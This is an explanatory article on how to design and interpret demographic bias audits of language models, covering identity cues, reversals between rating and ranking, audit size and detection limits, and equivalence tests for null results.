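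The remedy also depends on the cause. If the model reacts to a stated identity, removing the statement should help. If it reacts to an unrelated topic, the user would do better to start a new conversation, and the developer has to train the model to ignore irrelevant context.

The mix of topics also affects how far the result applies. About 61% of the PRISM conversations followed a request to discuss values or something controversial. With more ordinary topics, the same model could show a different gap between the same groups.

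### One group, four cues

If an audit measured a model's reaction to a group as such, it should reach much the same result whichever cue it used. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, by Manuel Tonneau and colleagues, tested this with 14.8 million prompts. The researchers extended the Oxford medical, legal and salary questions and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. They signalled that a user was Black or White in four ways:

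- **Names.** A note before the question gave the user's name. There were three lists, each with 50 names for every combination of race and gender.
- **Dialect.** A language model translated the questions into African American Vernacular English, and a native speaker checked the translations. The comparison was the original question in standard English.
- **Conversation history.** The question followed a real conversation with an American user from PRISM or the Community Alignment Dataset.
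- **Stated identity.** A note said, for example, that the user was a Black male.

The researchers also asked each model to classify the user as Black, White or unknown. The table gives the percentage of prompts with a Black cue for which the model answered "Black".

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | 99.4 | 65.1 | 99.3 |
| Dialect | 14.5 | 0.0 | 9.7 |
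| Names (three lists) | 4.7 to 11.2 | 0.0 | 8.6 to 35.6 |
| Conversation, PRISM | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Conversation, Community Alignment | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The Oxford audit used conversations as its identity cue, and they hardly ever led a model to identify a user as Black. But a model can treat a group differently without recognizing it. OLMo never classified a user as Black from dialect, yet it recommended salaries about 8% lower when the question was in African American Vernacular English. It may have been responding to the grammar or informality.

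The choice of cue often affected the answers more than the choice of group. In a check on 150 prompts per task, GPT-5.2 answered "yes" to between 72% and 92% of medical questions, depending on which cue the prompt contained, if any. In the main experiment, its "yes" rates for Black and White users were within 8% of each other for any one cue.

Tonneau and colleagues make the same point with correlations. For each prompt, they calculated how far a cue moved the average answer from the answer with no cue, then correlated these changes across prompts. The changes for Black and White users under the same cue had a correlation of 0.98, while the changes for the same group under different cues had an average correlation of 0.66.

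A correlation ignores any constant difference, so it would still be 1 if every answer for Black users were five points higher. The researchers also subtracted the same no-cue answers from every cue's results. Those answers came from only one run of each prompt for GPT-5.2 and three for the other models, so they contain a good deal of random variation, which affects all the measured changes. Even if no cue had any effect, two cues each averaged over 50 names would have a correlation close to 1, and a dialect prompt, with no more runs than the no-cue prompt, would have a correlation of about 0.7 with either of them. The observed correlations between dialect and the other cues averaged 0.49, so dialect probably does differ from the other cues, but by less than the contrast with 0.98 suggests.

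### How often the cues contradict each other

The comparison of average outcomes doesn't have this problem. For each cue, the researchers divided the average result for Black users by that for White users, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. These are the lowest and highest ratios across the cues:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.983 to 1.025 | 1.001 to 1.075 | 0.993 to 1.077 |
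| Legal | 0.950 to 1.000 | 0.984 to 1.063 | 0.959 to 1.024 |
| Salary | 0.994 to 1.015 | 0.920 to 1.006 | 0.999 to 1.018 |

Tonneau and colleagues report a reversal in eight of the nine cells, all except OLMo's medical answers. They counted a reversal if two cues had ratios on opposite sides of 1 and their 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. This definition doesn't require a meaningful difference in each direction. For Llama's legal answers, one cue put Black users at a 5% disadvantage, while the cue at the other extreme showed almost no difference. The extremes differ from 1 by at least 1% in both directions in only three cells: Llama's medical answers and the legal answers of OLMo and GPT-5.2. For gender, they again found reversals in eight of nine cells, and all the ratios were between 0.976 and 1.046.

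The paper also estimates how often an auditor who used only one cue would reach a different conclusion from the majority of cues. The possible conclusions were an advantage for one group, an advantage for the other, or no difference. The single cue disagreed with the majority in 23 of 71 cases for race (32.4%) and 14 of 62 for gender (22.6%). The paper describes these as cases where the audit would misstate the direction of the difference, but they also include cases where only the single cue or only the majority showed a difference. The majority is also not necessarily right, since each list of names counted as a separate cue, which gave names three votes and dialect one.

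The ratios may also be less precise than they appear. Each race's conversation cue used 100 conversations per dataset, repeated before thousands of questions. If the confidence intervals treat every response as independent, they are too narrow, for the same reason as in the earlier calculation of conversation shifts. Some of the smaller reversals might disappear with another 100 conversations, but the larger ones, such as the legal ratios of 0.959 and 1.024 for GPT-5.2, are less likely to.

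Finally, the researchers used regressions to investigate why the cues differed. The prompt's reading level predicted the answers in all nine cells, and the race the model guessed predicted them in seven. In those seven, the guessed race had a larger coefficient than the race the cue was meant to signal. For GPT-5.2's salary recommendations, the coefficients were $1,239 for the guessed race and $238 for the intended one. But the models seldom guessed "Black" unless the prompt said so, so the guess may mainly identify prompts that state an identity. Its coefficient could therefore reflect the effect of the prompt stating a race rather than the model inferring one.

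### Stated identities have the most effect

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues on seven models. Four cues placed a name or a stated identity in either the system prompt, which contains standing instructions, or the user's message. The other two were conversations by real people and conversations written by language models. Eight tasks and three characteristics (age, gender and ethnicity) gave 24 combinations to test for each cue.

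A name in the system prompt produced a significant difference between groups in only 1 of the 24 combinations, compared with 9 for real conversations and 20 for an identity stated in the user's message. In only two of the nine combinations where real conversations produced a difference, another cue showed the same pattern of significant differences. On two tasks, judging who was at fault in a personal dispute and writing about political issues, the order of Black and White users reversed between conversations and stated identities.

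Despite these disagreements, results under different cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. Weeber and colleagues correlated the results themselves, not the changes from a version without a cue, so much of the correlation arises because some questions get more "yes" answers than others whatever the cue. Results from two cues can therefore correlate this highly and still support contradictory findings about bias.

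The researchers suggest that models treat a stated identity as a request for personalized advice. On the Oxford questions, stating that the user was older raised recommended salaries by up to $5,000 and the rate of advice to see a doctor by more than ten percentage points. The other cues had no such effect. Since people seldom state their age when they ask about a salary, an audit that uses only stated identities could overstate the differences most users experience.

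The findings on conversations are less certain. Each group had only five conversations, the researchers did not control their content, and the significance tests treated every response as a separate observation. If one of the five happened to be about job hunting or luxury travel, its effect could look like a difference between groups.

*Dialect vs Demographics* found a similar contrast on short writing tasks. Google's Gemma 3 failed to complete the tasks 7.5 percentage points more often for Black users than for White users when the prompt stated their race. The gap was only about 0.6 points when the prompt signalled race through dialect.

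### Wording the results

An auditor can avoid most of these problems by describing the cue instead of attributing the result to a group in general. The examples in this table are invented.

| Cue | What else may differ between the groups | Wording that the evidence would support |
|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | Little, if only the label changes | "Telling the model that the user was Black, not White, changed its answers to 30 of 100 questions." |
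| Name | Age, class or how common the name is | "Users with these 50 names got lower salary recommendations than users with those 50." |
| Dialect | Grammar, formality and reading level | "Questions in African American Vernacular English got fewer favourable answers than the same questions in standard English." |
| Earlier conversation | Topic, length, tone and the chatbot's replies | "After the women's conversations, the model recommended a doctor more often than after the men's." |

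In the Oxford audit, Llama3's sensitivity score of just under 50% means that its answers to roughly 50 of 102 medical questions differed significantly between conversations held by Black and by White PRISM participants. The bias coefficients for salary show that both models suggested lower figures after the non-White participants' conversations. These results don't establish that Llama3 reacts to being told that a user is Black on half of all medical questions, or that a non-White applicant who opened a new chat would get a lower salary figure.

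Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several cues that people really use, checking what each one conveys besides identity, and reporting the result for each cue along with the range. A single average across cues could hide opposite effects, just as an average across questions can.

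## Audit size, detection limits and findings of no difference

An auditor with a limited budget has to choose between asking a few questions many times, which estimates the sensitivity scores better, and asking many questions a few times, which estimates the bias coefficient better.

Suppose the budget is 10,000 calls per group. As in the earlier examples, answers to one question vary between calls with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the effects of identity vary between questions with a standard deviation of 0.05. With K calls per question in each group, the estimated effect on one question has a standard error of 0.10 × √(2/K). The choice of Q questions adds an error of 0.05/√Q to the average effect.

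| Questions × calls per question | Standard error, one question | Expected sensitivity score | Error in the average from the choice of questions | Standard error of the average, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 | 0.014 | 59% | 0.0050 | 0.0052 |
| 1,000 × 10 | 0.045 | 19% | 0.0016 | 0.0021 |
| 10,000 × 1 | 0.141 | 6% | 0.0005 | 0.0015 |

The scores assume that the effects are normally distributed around zero and that the auditor knows how noisy the answers are. The model is the same in every row. Going from 100 questions to 1,000 makes the average about two and a half times as precise, but cuts the expected sensitivity score by two thirds.

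On the same assumptions, an auditor estimates the spread of effects across questions most precisely with 2 × 0.10² / 0.05² = 8 calls per question. With only one call per question, the auditor can't tell real differences between questions from noise.

### What repeated calls and extra questions are worth

Repeating each question soon adds little precision to a model's average score. In an example from Miller where question difficulty is evenly spread, running each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average by a third, and more runs can cut it by at most two-thirds in total.

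*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this limit on 99 programming problems. Sixteen models attempted each problem five times with each of two prompts. About 80% of the time, a model either passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five. Unlimited repetition would therefore have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model, and by 23% at most.

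Repeating each question helps more in an identity audit than in a test on programming problems. Programming problems vary greatly in difficulty, but in an identity audit both groups get the same questions, so differences in difficulty cancel. The only variation left between questions is in the identity effect, and it may be small compared with the noise. In the example above, unlimited calls per question would make the interval two-thirds narrower than one call would.

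The best number of calls also depends on what a good question costs. Zhou and colleagues derive a formula for this. Adapted to a comparison of two groups, it becomes

best number of calls per group = (noise / spread of effects) × √(cost of a question / cost of a call)

With the figures above, the first factor is 2. The auditor should make 10 calls per question if writing and checking a question costs as much as 25 calls, and 100 if it costs as much as 2,500. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) likewise finds that the best split depends on how much the items differ, so an auditor needs a small pilot to estimate those differences.

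Extra questions help only if they are really different. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 100 maths problems from a collection in which each template has many variants. A model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. If questions from the same source have a correlation of ρ and each source supplies V of them, the variance grows by a factor of about

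1 + (V − 1) × ρ

The correlation for the maths templates was about 0.74. If an auditor wrote 1,000 questions by making ten variants of each of 100, and the identity effects were as strongly correlated within each set of variants, the error from the choice of questions would be 0.0044, compared with 0.0016 for 1,000 independent questions. That is only slightly smaller than the error with 100 questions. Other sources of correlation matter less. In Qiu's second dataset, real programming tasks from the same software project had a correlation of only about 0.04.

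### The smallest effect an audit would find

The detection limit is usually defined as the effect that a test would find 80% of the time. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, it is 2.8 standard errors.

| Design | One question | One question, with Bonferroni correction | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 | 4.0 points | 6.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 × 10 | 12.5 points | 21.9 points | 0.6 points |

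With 1,000 questions, the auditor would miss many ten-point effects on single questions, and nearly all of them after correcting for multiple testing.

The sizes of published effects partly reflect these limits. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports effects of 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points from an automated search for biases. The smallest, up to 2.2 points, were found in experiments with larger samples or less strict corrections. Biases this small may well have gone undetected in the other experiments.

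### From "not significant" to "no difference that matters"

Reporting a p-value above 0.05 as "no difference" is one of the most widespread errors in science, according to *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026). Such a p-value can mean that the difference is negligible, or that the study was too small or too noisy to detect a larger one.

An equivalence test can distinguish evidence that any difference is negligible from a mere failure to detect one. The auditor first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, say two percentage points in either direction. The auditor then tests whether the data rule out a difference above +2 points and, separately, whether they rule out one below −2. If the data rule out both at the 0.05 level, the groups count as equivalent within that margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies inside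 the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error rate at one end of it.

These invented results show the possible outcomes with a margin of ±2 points:

| Estimated difference | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | −3.4 to 4.4 | −2.8 to 3.8 | Inconclusive |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | −0.3 to 1.3 | Equivalent, no significant difference |
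| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.3 to 1.7 | A real difference, but within the margin |
| 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 to 4.0 | 2.2 to 3.8 | A real difference, outside the margin |

Even when identity has no effect, the auditor has an 80% chance of showing equivalence only if the margin is at least 2.9 standard errors. An audit too small to reliably detect a two-point difference is therefore also too small to reliably rule one out.

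Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the equivalence margin in advance, based on the smallest effect of interest, so that a researcher can't widen it later to fit the result. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the narrowest margin its data allow, but calls it an "exclusion bound" instead of claiming equivalence. If the bound is too wide to be useful, the paper treats the result as inconclusive. Tomek and colleagues say no universal rule can set the margin, because it depends on the consequences of a difference. A two-point difference may be trivial for film recommendations but serious for emergency care.

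Auditors can also add a disparity of known size to the data and check that the analysis recovers it. This can expose coding errors or a faulty regression that would otherwise produce a false finding of no difference.

### A reversal between rating and ranking

Lukk (2026) built *FairFund-Bench* to explain why earlier audits disagreed about which groups language models favour. It contains 600 requests for help with rent, medical bills or education, written from 75 templates and modelled on real GoFundMe campaigns. Only the name signals the claimant's race and gender. Fourteen models rated each request individually from 1 to 5, ranked several requests side by side, and divided $10,000 among them.

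| Group, compared with White claimants | Rating points (95% interval) | Rank positions (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) | No significant difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | −0.044 (−0.090 to 0.002) |
| Asian | +0.05 (0.005 to 0.09) | −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |

The models thus favoured minority claimants when rating and disadvantaged some of them when ranking. The reversal is clear only for Asian claimants, and the effects are small. The regressions had a random intercept for each model but, as far as the paper describes, no random slopes, so the intervals may be too narrow for claims about other requests.

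When the requests differed only in the claimants' names, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the requests also told different stories, it did so in only 2% of comparisons by race, and the average gap between White claimants and other groups grew from $36 to $121. Lukk concludes that obvious audits understate bias. That may be right, but the gaps are absolute values, so random variation in the amounts makes their average larger. Equal splits have no such variation, so part of the increase could come from noise.

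### The same test in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal also occurs in decisions that regulators watch. They took 12 job applications, 12 credit files and 12 emergency cases, and presented each under the 40 names that Lukk had used. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated them one at a time, made yes/no decisions about them, and ranked them in sets of four. The study took 40,726 requests.

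Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons: four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female) in three domains and three formats. None was significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Their main test, fixed in advance, was whether the result for Black applicants in hiring differed between rating and ranking. The estimated difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17. They acknowledge that the interval is wide enough to include a reversal as large as Lukk's, so they rely more on equivalence tests. They set the margins for these tests at the largest disparities Lukk had reported, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions.

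| Black applicants compared with White | Estimate (95% interval) | Detection limit | Narrowest margin that the data support | Margin set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating | +0.047 (0.002 to 0.092) | 0.064 | 0.084 | 0.090 |
| Hiring, ranking, original data | +0.03 (−0.15 to 0.20) | 0.251 | 0.174 | 0.067 |
| Hiring, ranking, with extra data | +0.008 (−0.044 to 0.060) | 0.074 | 0.052 | 0.067 |

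The original ranking data were inconclusive. The researchers disclose that they collected 12,000 more ranked applications after seeing those data, and the combined data met the margin. The detection limits for ranking were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so a disparity of the size Lukk found could have gone unnoticed in either domain.

The ranking test also doesn't quite match the finding it is meant to check. Lukk found a ranking penalty for Asian claimants but not for Black claimants. Vohra and Ravikiran's equivalence test compares Black with White applicants. They found no significant penalty for Asian applicants either, but they report no equivalence test for that group.

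The rating results are closer to Lukk's than "none of 36" suggests. Ratings favoured Black applicants by 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 in lending, about half of Lukk's figure. The lending interval runs from 0.016 to 0.074, which implies a p-value of about 0.002, and a result needed 0.0014 or less to survive the correction on its own. The researchers say that a small, consistent advantage would fit the data.

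To check the sensitivity of their analysis, they planted four disparities in the triage rankings:

| Planted size | Recovered size (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 (−0.12 to 0.17) |
| 0.10 | 0.08 (−0.07 to 0.22) |
| 0.25 | 0.19 (0.14 to 0.25) |
| 0.50 | 0.48 (0.33 to 0.62) |

The estimates follow the planted sizes, but the analysis could not distinguish the two smaller disparities from zero, and those are the sizes in dispute. Planting a disparity in the rankings tests only the statistical analysis, not whether the models associated the names with the intended groups, which the researchers did not measure.

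The order in which applicants were listed also had an effect. The first applicant in a set gained 0.11 positions (0.03 to 0.18), or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The interval for the difference includes zero, so the data don't show that list order has the larger effect. An auditor who always listed the White applicant first could still mistake an effect of list order for one of race.

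The researchers found another such error in their own work. When they reworded the rating instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower, but the schedule had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the difference was 0.01 points.

It remains unclear why Lukk's results differ. Lukk's ranking task required a strict order, while Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, and the models tied every set of applications that differed only in the names. The models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties were not specific to race. When Vohra and Ravikiran ran Lukk's aid requests on their five models, both effects had the same direction as before, but neither was significant. Vohra and Ravikiran also caution that they used only names as cues, tested few applications and five models, and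 ran most models with reasoning switched off.

### Pain ratings and opioid decisions

Young and Matthews tested whether language models repeat a well-documented disparity among doctors, who give less pain treatment to patients from racial minorities. They described each patient as a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, either directly or through a name, and compared each of the other seven identities with the White man. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided about opioids. Young and Matthews first tested four small models on six cases they had written, then 17 models in 24 configurations on the same cases. They also tested most of these on 50 cases from Q-Pain, a published set written by a clinician.

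Answers were paired by seed, a number that fixes the random choices a model makes when it generates text. Using the same seed for both prompts should cancel some of the random variation. With a small Mistral model, answers changed about a third as often when the seeds matched as when they differed. Matching seeds made no difference for half of the configurations that accepted a seed, including all those with reasoning switched on or set to high effort.

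In the second study, none of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. But 672 of them used the six original cases. The unit of analysis was the case, and with six cases the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, so these comparisons had practically no chance of being significant after the correction, whatever the models answered.

The result also depends on which tests the correction covers. When the researchers applied it separately to the seven identities within each combination of model, cue and outcome, six differences were significant, all in favour of Black patients. In four, pain ratings were 0.15 to 0.17 points higher than for the White man. In the other two, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning offered opioids to Black men and women about ten percentage points more often.

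The equivalence tests were much more conclusive for pain ratings than for opioids:

| Outcome, 238 comparisons each on the Q-Pain cases | Equivalent within | Number equivalent | Margin needed to cover all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain rating | ±0.25 points | 237 | 0.253 points |
| Opioid offered | ±10 percentage points | 229 | 16.3 percentage points |
| High dose chosen | ±10 percentage points | 222 | 15.7 percentage points |

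All 574 differences in pain ratings across both sets of cases were equivalent to zero within the original margin of one point. Young and Matthews chose that margin because a change of about two points matters to patients with chronic pain, but they consider the margin generous. The ratings also had little variation in which bias could appear. In the first study, the case explained 86% to 100% of the variation, and one model gave each case the same rating regardless of the patient.

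For opioids, the first study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. The Q-Pain cases narrowed this range, but only 170 of the 238 differences in offers met the five-point margin for equivalence. Nine of the 17 configurations offered opioids to the White man at least 95% of the time, so they could have offered them to anyone else at most five percentage points more often.

Answers varied far more between models than between patients. Across models, the share of answers recommending the high dose for the White man ranged from 6% to 93%. Even two copies of Gemma 3 12B, one local and one hosted, differed by about a quarter in how often they chose the high dose, so an auditor can't assume that a result for one copy applies to the other.

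### What carries over to audits of users

In all three audits, the identity cue describes someone the model is judging, not the person asking, so the findings don't show how a model treats its users. A model that rates Black and White patients' pain equally might still give Black and White users different advice about their own pain, especially if the cue is a long conversation instead of a name.

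The statistical methods do carry over. An auditor of benefits advice could set a margin for the difference in "eligible" answers, state the detection limit, and add an artificial two-point gap to the recorded probabilities before testing for a real one. Checks for order and format effects are also useful wherever the model compares or scores options for a user.

### Effects that an overall null can miss

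None of these null results rules out effects on single questions that cancel out in the average. Vohra and Ravikiran averaged over 12 applications per domain. When they left out each application in turn, no main result moved by more than 0.02 standard deviations. Removing one of 12 applications moves the average by an eleventh of that application's distance from it, so the effect on a single application could still differ from the average by about 0.2 standard deviations. The average effect on hiring ratings was only 0.04 standard deviations.

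Young and Matthews also averaged over cases, and ran each Q-Pain case three times per identity and cue. Even if a model offered opioids in all three runs for one identity and in none for another, an exact test on that case would give a p-value of 0.10, so no single case could have shown a statistically significant difference.

The rerun baselines suggest some scattered effects. Qwen3 235B gave different answers on whether to give the high dose in 12.0% of pairs when the patients' names differed, and in 7.8% when the prompts were identical. The excess of 0.042 estimates the average squared effect, as shown earlier. It could come from effects of about 20 percentage points on every case, or from complete reversals in about 4% of comparisons. Yet all seven of the model's average differences were equivalent to zero within ten percentage points.

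This was the largest excess among 102 results, so chance probably exaggerates it. The model may also have reacted to particular names rather than to race or sex. The median excess was 0.005, but even that would mean typical effects of about seven percentage points for a yes/no decision.

To rule out scattered effects, an auditor can report an upper confidence limit for their spread. If identity had no effect at all, the design with 100 questions and 100 calls would typically exclude a spread above 0.7 percentage points, while the design with 1,000 questions and 10 calls would typically exclude one above 1.2 points. A limit of 1.2 points would still allow an effect of 38 points on one question in 1,000. But that effect would be more than eight standard errors from zero, so testing each question separately would detect it even after a Bonferroni correction.
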